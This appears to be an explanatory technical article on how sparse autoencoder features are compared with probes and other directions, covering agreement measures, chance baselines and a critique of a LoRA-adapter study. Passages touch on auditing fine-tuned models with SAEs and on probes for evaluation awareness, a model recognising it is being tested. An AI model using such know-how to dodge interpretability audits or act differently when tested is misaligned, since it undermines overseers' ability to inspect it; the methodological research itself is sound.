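# Comparing Learned Features with Sparse Autoencoder Features: What Agreement Can and Cannot Show About Meaning

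## What is compared and how agreement is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another, larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, mostly apply SAEs to language models. They also use SAEs to support findings made with other methods. For example, a researcher who has found a direction that they believe represents deception or the French language looks for an SAE direction close to it and reports the closeness as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on which objects the researcher compared, how high the score would have been anyway, and whether the two directions respond to a text's meaning or only to the words it contains.

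### From an activation to a sparse sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in research, this vector has 768 entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers first hoped to find meaning in individual neurons, the single entries of a hidden layer. This failed because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

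SAEs start from a different idea: properties correspond to directions in the space of activations, and a model packs in more such directions than it has dimensions. Write a for an activation. Each unit i of the SAE first computes a number

hᵢ = σ(eᵢ · a + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is the unit's encoder direction, cᵢ is a constant, and σ is a function that turns most results into exact zeros, for instance by keeping only the k largest. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as

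â = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ,

where dᵢ is the unit's decoder direction and b is a fixed offset. Training makes the squared difference between a and â small while a penalty, or the fixed limit k, keeps the number of nonzero terms low. The largest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has 98,304 units, of which about 44 are active on an average token. Doubling hᵢ and halving dᵢ would leave the sum unchanged, so authors usually fix the length of dᵢ at 1.

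A latent is one such unit, with its activation hᵢ and its decoder direction dᵢ. The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions. A feature is a property of the text, or of the model's processing, that a latent may or may not capture. Training rewards accurate sums with few terms, and those terms need not match the natural divisions of the subject matter. Leask and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes. A small SAE might have latents for "blue" and "square" and use both for a blue square, whereas a larger one might have a latent for "blue square" and use one term instead of two. They also broke down the decoder direction of a GPT-2 latent for "Einstein" into parts that they could label "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

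A latent also has two directions, which can differ. The encoder direction determines when the latent becomes active, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between each latent's two directions. For published SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the layer averages are about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. They are much lower for published SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, used the inner product instead and found two clusters of latents, one with well-aligned directions and one with inner products near zero. They conjecture that the poorly aligned latents are artifacts of training.

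A comparison therefore has to state which direction it uses. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for the decoder, reasoning that encoder directions act as gates and lie at right angles to typical activations, which keeps the latent inactive most of the time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents separately by encoder direction and by decoder direction. The choice matters most for detectors. As Brzozowski and Chung note, practitioners use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer a model, so a detector that scores poorly against every decoder direction might still closely match an encoder direction.

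### Which directions people compare with latents

The most common candidate from outside the SAE literature is a probe, a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as the sentiment of a review, from the model's activations. Its weights form a vector in the same space as the decoder directions, so the simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between that vector and a latent's decoder direction. Leask and colleagues use a score that also accounts for how active the latent is. They subtract the latent's mean activation on other texts from its mean on texts with the concept, then multiply the difference by the inner product of its decoder direction with the probe's weights. A latent whose direction matches the probe's still scores zero if its mean activation is the same on both sets of texts.

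A difference of means, which is simpler still, is the average activation over texts with a property minus the average over texts without it. Researchers add it to a model's activations to push the output towards that property. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares these vectors with SAE decoder directions using cosine similarity.

The candidate can also be a latent from another dictionary. For each latent in a larger SAE, Leask and colleagues found the highest cosine with any decoder direction in a smaller SAE, and they counted the latent as new if that value was below a threshold. They chose the threshold by testing whether adding latents to the smaller SAE improved reconstruction. The threshold was 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, the SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. A latent with a maximum cosine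 of 0.5 would therefore count as new in the GPT-2 SAEs but as a match in Gemma Scope.

Latents can also be compared with neurons and tokens. A neuron is one axis of its layer's space, so its cosine with a unit-length decoder direction is just one entry of that direction. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the model's input, and its unembedding is the corresponding vector at the output. Liu and Deng multiply encoder directions by embeddings to find the tokens that activate a latent, and decoder directions by unembeddings to find the tokens that the latent makes more likely. Agreement with a token vector links a latent to a word form but doesn't show whether the latent is linked to the word's meaning.

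### Three measures of agreement

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives three ways to score a pair of latents from SAEs at the same location in a model. Here, 1 and 2 label the latents, and E denotes the average over inputs.

Decoder cosine compares directions:

decoder cosine = d₁ · d₂ (both of length 1).

Co-activation similarity compares the inputs on which the latents are active, and how strongly:

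co-activation similarity = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] · E[h₂²]).

It runs from 0, when the latents are never active together, to 1, when their activations are proportional on every input.

Effect similarity compares what happens to the model's output when one removes each latent's contribution, an intervention called ablation. Let F be the rest of the model, from the activation to the output scores for the next token. Removing latent 1 changes the output by

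e₁ = F(a − h₁d₁) − F(a),

and e₂ is the same quantity for latent 2. Then

effect similarity = E[e₁ · e₂] / √(E[|e₁|²] · E[|e₂|²]).

This is 1 if the two removals always change the output in proportion, and −1 if they change it in opposite ways.

Decoder cosine similarity takes by far the least compute. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that it comes straight from the SAE's weights, with no need to run the model. It also works for candidates that have no activation of their own, such as a difference of means. Measuring the co-activation similarity between that vector and a latent requires first deciding when the vector counts as "active".

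*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) takes the absolute value of the cosine, so a direction and its exact opposite count as the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a toy model with known features to show that this can hide latents that fail to respond to the features they match. A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 of the features that the model represented well, by the usual standard of an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. But for two of the 22, the matching latent never became active when the feature was present. Both cosines were negative, with absolute values above 0.999. The toy model had stored two features as opposite ends of one line, and the SAE had learned a single latent for that line, which responded at only one end.

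### Two latents that agree and disagree

Decoder cosine and co-activation similarity can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with constructions of two latents each.

Suppose that all activations lie along a single direction g of length 1, and that four equally frequent inputs produce the activations 1g, 2g, 3g and 4g. Two latents share the work, both with decoder direction g:

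| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation to rebuild | 1g | 2g | 3g | 4g |
| Latent 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The contributions always add up correctly, so two SAEs that contain this pair both reconstruct the activation perfectly. Latent 1 of one SAE and latent 2 of the other have a decoder cosine of 1, but their co-activation similarity is 0 because the product h₁h₂ is zero on every input.

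In the opposite case, the activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times (g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Latent 1 has decoder direction g₁, latent 2 has decoder direction g₂, and both latents take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reconstruction is again exact. The decoder cosine is 0, but the co-activation similarity is 7.5 / √(7.5 · 7.5) = 1.

Values in between arise when one SAE uses several latents for what another represents with one. In the table's example, a third SAE might have a single latent with activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and direction g. Its decoder cosine with latent 2 is 1. Its co-activation similarity is 25 / √(30 · 25), or about 0.91, with latent 2, but only about 0.41 with latent 1, because latent 1 covers the weak activations.

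These constructions show what is possible, but not what training tends to produce. In practice, the two measures are often correlated. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounts for 87% of the variance in activation similarity. This supports using decoder cosine, which takes less compute, for close pairs in those SAEs. The result does not cover lower cosines, which a probe may well have with its nearest latent.

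### How effect similarity relates to the other two

Under one strong assumption, effect similarity is a product. For a small change in the activation, the output changes by approximately J times that change, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the entries of the activation. Removing latent 1 then changes the output by −h₁Jd₁. If J is the same for every input, Jd₁ and Jd₂ are fixed vectors, and they come out of the averages in the formula for effect similarity. What remains, as Suvorikova and colleagues show, is

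linearized effect similarity = co-activation similarity × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂).

Co-activation therefore limits how high linearized effect similarity can be. The two latents in the table have a similarity of 0 because they never activate on the same input, even though they share a direction.

The formula uses the cosine between the two decoder directions after J has transformed them, not before, and J can change the angle between them drastically. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, and take two decoder directions proportional to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v. Their cosine is 0.98. If the output of the later layers depends on v but not on u, the two latents push the output in exactly opposite directions, and with identical activations their effect similarity is −1. Perpendicular decoder directions can also have the same effect, if J maps both to the same vector.

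In a real language model, the layers that follow are nonlinear, so J varies with the text and the product no longer holds. Suvorikova and colleagues still derive a similar ceiling by using a version of co-activation that weights each input by how strongly the output responds there. The linear approximation can also fail when a latent's contribution is large. The same paper illustrates this with the one-dimensional function F(z) = z + Kz³. With K = 10, ablating a contribution of size 1 at z = 0 changes the output by −11, while the derivative predicts a change of −1.

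### Chance, significance and size

A chance baseline is the value a score takes when the correspondence is absent. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine averages zero and typically differs from it by about 0.04. The maximum cosine over a whole dictionary has a much higher baseline because it is the largest of many thousands of draws. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used independent random vectors as a control and found that the decoder directions of its SAEs had slightly more high cosines than the control. Random vectors are not always the right comparison. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) followed an SAE on the small model Pythia-160M through training and matched its final decoder directions with its random initial ones. The average cosine was 0.895, even though the initial directions had no learned meaning. Bal looked up the nearest latents for 83 concepts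 in a published GPT-2 SAE and found that a handful of decoder directions were nearest to dozens of unrelated concepts. Unlike random vectors, a control that used unrelated concepts would expose these directions. Co-activation similarity also has a baseline, which is 0.5 for two latents that are each active on half of all tokens, independently and at constant strength.

The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if there were no real correspondence. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value falls below a limit such as 0.05 or 0.01. The chance that a match is an accident also depends on how plausible the match was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this chance is 1%. A low p-value is also weaker evidence when someone runs many tests. Testing a meaningless candidate against all 98,304 latents of a large SAE, at a limit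 of 0.01, should produce about 983 significant results. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests.

Effect size is how large a difference or an agreement is, regardless of how certain we are that it exists. It is unrelated to effect similarity. With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on a very small language model and measured their average disagreement on stories about animals and on stories about families. They used optimal transport, a method that distributes the activity of one dictionary's latents over those of another. Disagreement was 2.57% higher on family stories. This difference is small but statistically significant, because its 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, excluded zero.

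Raw changes in activation are hard to compare across latents because some latents vary on a far larger scale than others, so Droste and colleagues divide each change by the latent's standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. They studied how pairs of latents in Pythia-160M jointly give rise to a target latent one layer later. They ablated one latent of the pair and called the effect strong if the target's activation changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. Of all the combinations they tested, 14.5% had a strong effect. The share was 70.2% where the ablated latent's decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target's. A lower cosine did not rule out a strong effect, since in 88.0% of the strong cases neither latent of the pair reached 0.7. The 88.0% describes transitions between layers, so it is not an error rate for matching two dictionaries at one location.

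A permutation test obtains a p-value by shuffling labels. For example, suppose a latent has a higher average activation on four sentences about money than on four about other things. There are 70 ways to assign four "money" labels to the eight sentences. If the true labelling gives a larger gap than each of the other 69, the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With more data, one draws a few thousand random shuffles instead of trying every labelling. Shuffling tokens one by one makes chance agreement look rarer than it is, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Shuffling also breaks every link between sentences and labels at once, so the test can't show which link produced the gap. If all four money sentences contain the word "bank" and the others do not, a latent that responds to "bank" passes the test as easily as one that responds to money.

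### Telling words from meanings

A lexical feature tracks particular word forms, tokens or surface cues, whatever they mean in context. A semantic feature tracks meaning. To tell them apart one needs a test with two sides: change the words and keep the meaning, then keep the words and change the meaning. For a latent that supposedly stands for financial institutions, four sentences show the pattern:

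| Sentence | A latent for the token "bank" | A latent for financial institutions |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refused her a loan. | active | active |
| The lender refused her a mortgage. | silent | active |
| They had lunch on the bank of the river. | active | silent |
| They had lunch in the park. | silent | silent |

Only the sentences in the two middle rows distinguish the hypotheses, so a collection of texts made up mainly of sentences like the first and last cannot distinguish them, however large it is.

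Testing whether a latent tracks meaning requires both paraphrases and sentences that use the same word in a different sense. A latent that responds to a list of words (bank, lender, mortgage, loan) stays active when a sentence about a bank is paraphrased with other words from the list, but it also activates on "river bank", which shows that it is lexical. A latent that is silent on "river bank" may still be responding to the phrase "the bank refused" rather than its meaning, and only a paraphrase will show that.

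Suppose two methods each find the "bank" latent, with the same decoder direction and an activation of 5 on every occurrence of the token and 0 elsewhere. Their decoder cosine, co-activation similarity and effect similarity are all 1. A permutation test that shuffles the inputs of one against those of the other will give about as small a p-value as the number of shuffles allows. Yet both latents activate on "bank" in a text about a river, and neither activates on a text about a lender that doesn't use the word. The agreement is good evidence that the direction is present in the model's activations and is not an artifact of either method. It cannot show that the direction represents banking, because both methods used the same activations and could both pick up the token's identity from them. The same problem can arise with a probe. If every training text about finance contains "bank", the token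 is enough to predict the label, and the latent nearest to the probe may well be the one for the token.

Such cases occur in practice. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* reports that two of the latents most active on mathematical reasoning problems had very similar decoder directions and shared "The" as a top activating word.

Published labels need the same scrutiny. Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if the tokens it promotes form a coherent cluster, and one of their three criteria is similar spelling. In Gemma-2-9B, one qualifying latent has the top tokens "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exc" and "eks". Another promotes "your" together with Thai, Lithuanian and Korean forms for "you" and "your". Ablation confirms that such latents affect the output, whether they promote spelling fragments or words. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing one changed the score of its top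 token more than removing a comparable latent outside the group did. The "your" latent is more likely to represent meaning, since its tokens share neither spelling nor script, but the token list shows only that it promotes different words with similar meanings. Testing whether it distinguishes different meanings of the same word would also require sentences in which "your" doesn't refer to the person addressed, as in "your average commuter".

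## An adapter's dictionary against Gemma Scope: what chance alone produces

A match between two directions can be evidence about meaning only if it is closer than chance would produce. The maximum cosine expected by chance is easy to misjudge. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained on the effects of fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning creates features in a largely separate part of the activation space. But the typical cosine behind that conclusion is almost exactly what random directions would produce.

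### The comparison

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with few trainable parameters. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction for each chosen weight matrix W, so that the layer uses W + (α/r)BA. B has r columns, A has r rows, α is a fixed scale, and the rank r is small. Together, the corrections form an adapter. At rank 4, the adapter for Gemma-2-9B had about 4.5 million trainable parameters, or 0.048% of the model's total.

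Prasanth K, an independent researcher, trained four adapters with ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset. The next step was to run 2,000 examples through the original and the adapted model and to subtract one activation from the other:

delta = adapted activation − original activation.

The adapters changed only the matrices of the attention layers. But a delta at a late layer contains more than the local correction BA, because changes made by earlier adapters also alter the outputs of the network's fixed parts. Deltas at layer 38 were 15 to 18 times as long as those at layer 5.

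Prasanth K trained 24 SAEs on the deltas, one for each combination of four ranks and six layers. Each has 16,384 latents, as does the Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer, and the activations have 3,584 dimensions. Each delta latent's score is its maximum cosine with any of the Gemma Scope decoder directions.

The preprint tabulates this score for seven combinations of rank and layer, with means between 0.070 and 0.071 and medians between 0.0655 and 0.0671. More than 99% of the latents score below 0.3, although one figure's title puts that share at about 65%. Only 0.01 to 0.02% score above 0.7, or one to four latents per SAE. The table lists the expected value for random vectors as approximately 0, and Prasanth K describes a mean of 0.071 as slightly above that.

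### The largest of 16,384 random cosines

Zero is the right baseline for a single random cosine, which has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.0167 for d = 3,584. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proved that in high dimensions the angles between random directions, suitably rescaled, follow a normal distribution. Even for one cosine, then, chance is what *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls, in a related setting, "a distribution rather than a point". A maximum cosine is the highest of 16,384 draws from that distribution.

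The preprint does not contain the following calculation, which needs only the number of directions N = 16,384 and the dimension d = 3,584. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. One random cosine is below m with probability Φ(m√d), and N independent ones are all below m with probability Φ(m√d)^N. The median m of the maximum therefore solves

Φ(m√d)^N = 1/2.

Taking the Nth root gives Φ(m√d) = 2^(−1/16,384), or about 0.999958. Φ reaches that value at m√d = 3.93. Since √d is 59.87, the median is 3.93 / 59.87 = 0.0657. The mean is slightly higher, about 0.0663, because the distribution of maxima has a longer upper tail.

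The reported medians of 0.0655 to 0.0671 are similar to these values, so a typical delta latent is about as close to its nearest Gemma Scope latent as a random direction would be.

A common rough formula for the maximum is √(2 ln N / d). Here it gives 0.0736, which is 12% above the exact median of 0.0657, because it keeps only the leading term for very large N and omits a negative term that shrinks slowly as N grows. The formula still shows that dimension matters more than dictionary size. Doubling the dictionary raises the exact median only to 0.068, while halving the dimension raises it to 0.093.

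### What random directions cannot explain

The random directions in this calculation are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Isotropic chance accounts for the middle of the reported distribution but not for its upper end. Between 0.23% and 0.59% of the latents, or about 38 to 97 in each SAE, have a maximum cosine above 0.3. In 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 18 standard deviations from zero. Comparing two such dictionaries involves 268 million cosines, and by isotropic chance the highest would typically be about 0.098. The probability that any would exceed 0.3 is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

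The real Gemma Scope directions are not independent of one another, but this does not make chance a plausible explanation. The probability that an isotropic candidate lands within a given angle of at least one of N fixed directions is at most N times the probability for one, however the N directions are arranged. The bound of 10⁻⁶⁰ already uses this inequality.

At layer 5 and rank 4, the reported mean exceeds the chance mean by about 0.0043. Latents above 0.3 can account for at most about 0.0015 of this excess, even if every latent between 0.3 and 0.7 were at 0.7 and every latent above that were at 1. Other latents must therefore lie somewhat above chance but below 0.3. The average of 0.071 combines a large group of latents at the chance level with a small group of geometric matches. Prasanth K compared directions but did not examine which texts activate those latents, so the matches could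 concern words, meanings or something else, such as a direction that is active on almost all text.

### Latents that may never have learned

If many latents of the delta SAEs were dead, a large group would match Gemma Scope only at chance level. A dead latent never activates on the data, so it contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Changing its decoder direction would not change the error, so ordinary training leaves that direction near its random starting value. Its maximum cosine with Gemma Scope then follows the chance distribution, whatever the adapter did.

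The reported medians are consistent with such a mixture. If 81% of an SAE's latents were random and the other 19% all had higher values, the same calculation as before would give an overall median of 0.0671, the value reported for layer 22. A median of 0.066 would be consistent with nearly all latents being random.

There are some reasons to expect many dead latents here. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B have more dead latents when the activations effectively fill fewer dimensions. Deltas from low-rank adapters may well fill few dimensions. Prasanth K argues that they do not, because their variance is above zero in all 3,584 coordinates, but even vectors scattered along a single line vary in every coordinate unless the line is perpendicular to one of the axes. Training can also leave whole dictionaries close to their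 random start, as in *Feature Lottery?*.

Some dead latents, however, do not look random but have almost the same direction as a live one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines a Gemma Scope SAE with about 262,000 latents, trained on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Some of its live latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, and in each case that neighbour was dead on more than 250 million tokens.

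Prasanth K does not report how many latents were dead. This matters because dead latents affect any score computed from the decoder alone, even though they change nothing that the SAE computes (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*). One could test their effect by discarding latents that never activate on fresh text and recomputing the maximum cosines. If the median rose well above 0.066, the apparent separation was largely a product of unused latents. The claim that adapters use unfamiliar directions would become more credible if the median did not change.

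### Angles between random subspaces

The preprint's second measure compares the subspaces spanned by the 256 leading directions of each decoder matrix, which Prasanth K found by singular value decomposition. He computed the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the 256th.

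The angles averaged 73.7 degrees across the 24 SAEs. About 66% exceeded 70 degrees, the preprint's threshold for nearly orthogonal, and none fell below 20 degrees. Prasanth K calls this "rigorous geometric confirmation" that the two subspaces are substantially separated.

Random subspaces look much the same. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived the distribution of these angles for large dimensions. For two subspaces of dimension k in a space of dimension d, with k at most d/2, write α = k/d. The density of an angle θ is then proportional to

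√(4α(1 − α) − cos²θ) / sin θ,

and it is zero wherever cos²θ exceeds 4α(1 − α). With k = 256 and d = 3,584, α is 1/14, and the smallest angle comes to about 59 degrees. Integrating the density numerically gives a mean of 76.6 degrees, with about 75% of the angles above 70 degrees. Neither figure appears in the preprint.

| | Isotropic chance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Median maximum cosine | 0.0657 | 0.0655 to 0.0671 |
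| Mean maximum cosine | 0.0663 | 0.0701 to 0.0714 |
| Latents with a maximum cosine above 0.3 | 0% | 0.23 to 0.59% |
| Mean principal angle | 76.6° | 72.4° to 75.0° |
| Principal angles above 70° | about 75% | 62.9 to 69.5% |
| Principal angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

The subspaces are thus slightly closer to each other than random ones would be. The lack of angles below 20 degrees is not evidence of separation, since random subspaces of this size have no angles below about 59 degrees. The same effect occurs in canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) explains that sample correlations can be far from zero even when all the true ones are zero.

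Prasanth K also varied the subspace dimension from 64 to 512, found that the mean angle stayed within 2 degrees of the reported values, and treats this as a sign of robustness. For random subspaces, however, the mean falls from 83.5 degrees at 64 dimensions to 70.6 at 512. If the measured mean hardly changes, the 64 leading directions of the two dictionaries are at least 6 degrees closer than chance, while the 512-dimensional subspaces are about as far apart as random ones or slightly farther. This suggests that the dictionaries share some of their most prominent directions.

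### The other evidence for separation

Two further results in the preprint do not use decoder directions. One is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens relative to one another. CKA between the original activations and the deltas was 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18 and 0.67 to 0.69 at layer 38. It rises severalfold between middle and late layers while the cosines and angles barely change, so the three measures do not support the same conclusion about how separate the activations and deltas are, although Prasanth K presents them as doing so.

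Gemma Scope also reconstructs the deltas badly. Its error, divided by the length of the delta, was between 1.13 and 2.46, whereas an SAE that always returned zero would score 1. One likely cause, unrelated to missing directions, is the fixed offset b, which Gemma Scope learned from full activations. Subtracting two activations removes the constant part they share, but the SAE still adds its offset. A fairer test would reconstruct the adapted and original activations separately and subtract the results, so that the offset cancels.

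The delta SAEs had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on text that Prasanth K had kept out of training, so they evidently learned something about the deltas. The preprint's headline improvement of 46 to 86% is relative to Gemma Scope's inflated errors, but the improvement over always predicting zero is 35 to 66%.

Prasanth K concludes from these results that an auditor who inspects a fine-tuned model with SAEs trained on the original could miss what the adapter added. That may be true, but the cosines and angles do not establish it. Prasanth K notes that the preprint lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the original model, which would show how much of the mismatch comes from SAE training. The adapted models also reportedly gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, which made it impossible to test whether the new latents affect behaviour.

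### When activations fill few dimensions

Isotropic directions give the lowest baseline that a match should exceed, and it is usually too low. An SAE learns its directions from activations, which do not vary equally in all directions. If most of their variance lies in a small part of the space, the directions in two dictionaries will tend to lie in that part, and directions from one will be close to directions from the other without representing the same feature.

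One can work out how much closer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, and let tr Σ be its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the total variance. Draw two independent vectors x and y from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. Their average squared length is

E[|x|²] = tr Σ.

For the inner product, averaging first over y and then over x gives

E[(x · y)²] = E[xᵀΣx] = tr(Σ²).

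The typical squared cosine is therefore about tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)². For isotropic directions it was 1/d, so the quantity that takes the place of d is

D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

This is the effective dimension, which researchers also call the participation ratio. If the variance is equal in all d dimensions, D equals d. If it is equal in 100 dimensions and zero in the others, D is 100. Putting D in place of d in the earlier formula gives a median chance maximum of 3.93/√D, or 0.39 for D = 100. The normal approximation is slightly off in so few dimensions, and the exact value for 100 equal dimensions is 0.38. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions, exact calculations give:

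| Effective dimension | Median maximum cosine by chance |
|---|---|
| 3,584 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.65 |

With 100 effective dimensions, practically every random direction would have a maximum cosine above 0.3, but with 3,584, none would. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.7 above which the preprint counts latents as shared, is therefore stricter in some activation spaces than in others.

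An effective dimension of 100 is not extreme. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured 43 for one set of activations from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In four models, the effective dimension was between about 9 and 15 at the token that determines whether a chat model refuses a request. Small samples limit such estimates, since 240 texts cannot give a value above 239, and the models did not include Gemma-2-9B.

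If deltas and original activations shared the same 100 effective dimensions, random directions drawn from those dimensions would score near 0.38. The adapter comparison's median of 0.066 would then be far below chance, a result that either separate subspaces or many dead latents would produce. Latents scoring between 0.3 and 0.4 would be unremarkable, even though isotropic random directions could not explain them.

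Deltas and original activations need not share a covariance, however. If Σ₁ belongs to the deltas and Σ₂ to the original activations, the same derivation gives a typical squared cosine of

tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂).

The ratio is zero if the two sets vary in perpendicular subspaces. Anyone can compute it from the activations without training an SAE. It measures the separation that the preprint's dictionaries were meant to reveal, and it gives the level of agreement expected by chance, which individual latents would have to exceed.

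### Random directions with a matched covariance

The effective dimension determines only the average squared cosine. The maximum also depends on how unequal the variances are, so a simulation is safer than the formula. To build a covariance-matched baseline, one estimates the covariance Σ from activations at the same layer and the same kinds of token, draws random vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scales them to length 1. These vectors have the uneven spread of the activations but contain no learned feature. One then computes each vector's maximum cosine with the real dictionary. The candidate's p-value is the share of random vectors that score at least as high as the candidate.

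A change of baseline has already weakened one finding about SAEs. Replacing an activation of GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions far more than replacing it with an isotropically random point at the same distance, which researchers had regarded as a pathology of SAEs. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison using a different random direction, the difference between two random activations whose covariance matched that of real ones. Most of the gap disappeared, though the result varied by layer. They also found that SAE decoder directions affected the output more than isotropic directions did, but whether they affected it more than the matched baseline depended on the type of SAE and how many latents it used per token.

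A similar correction can reduce the measured agreement between models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the six leading directions of models from different families. Shuffling the words gives a baseline of 0.025. A stricter baseline, which preserves how far each word is displaced and randomises only the direction, gives 0.636, so only about 9% of the overlap exceeds it.

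A matched baseline can also become so strict that nothing passes. In some models, one coordinate of the activations is so large that it dominates the covariance, and nearly all random draws then point along it. Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95th percentile of the cosine between covariance-matched random directions was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 for Qwen2.5-7B. A real match in Qwen would therefore need a cosine of almost exactly 1 to stand out. The proposed remedy is to divide every coordinate by its standard deviation and recompute both the real and the random directions in the rescaled space. This raised the effective dimension from 1.5 to 89 for Llama and from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen. Rescaling is not always enough. For one direction linked to refusal, it led to one conclusion and removing the dominant coordinates led to the opposite one. Reblitz-Richardson holds that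 no adjustment of the baseline can settle the question in such cases.

Matching the covariance of the activations may also be the wrong choice. All decoder directions have length 1, however weak or rare their latents are, so a dictionary can spread over more dimensions than the variance of the activations suggests. It still does not spread as evenly as random directions do. Borobia and colleagues measured leverage in 40 published matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders. A direction has high leverage if few others in the dictionary point the same way. Leverage varied by 9 to 47% around its average, compared with 0.5 to 2% in random matrices of the same shape.

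An alternative is to draw the random directions from a real dictionary. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) does this for an intervention on latents linked to personal information, replacing each latent's direction with those of 20 other live latents from the same SAE. The equivalent for a maximum cosine is to measure the cosine between each Gemma Scope latent and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, these cosines are well above those of random directions, though few are extremely high. If the dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B are similar, a delta latent with a maximum cosine of 0.066 is farther from its nearest Gemma Scope latent than Gemma Scope latents typically are from their own nearest neighbours.

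## A probe for evaluation awareness and its nearest autoencoder features

Two directions may match more closely than chance because they share something other than the concept being studied. For example, the SAE latents closest to a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, are closer to the probe than random directions would be. Yet the ones with a published interpretation concern digits, capital letters and fragments of Unicode text.

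### A dictionary built from labels

Researchers first compared SAEs with directions learned from labels to evaluate the SAEs. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked against them. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a substitute for the true features in one task, which they call a supervised feature dictionary. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", which GPT-2 small can do. Earlier research had traced the parts of the network that do this and found that they carry three attributes: the name that completes the sentence, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

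For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues took the mean activation over sentences with that value and subtracted the mean over all sentences:

u(Mary) = E[a | the answer is Mary] − E[a].

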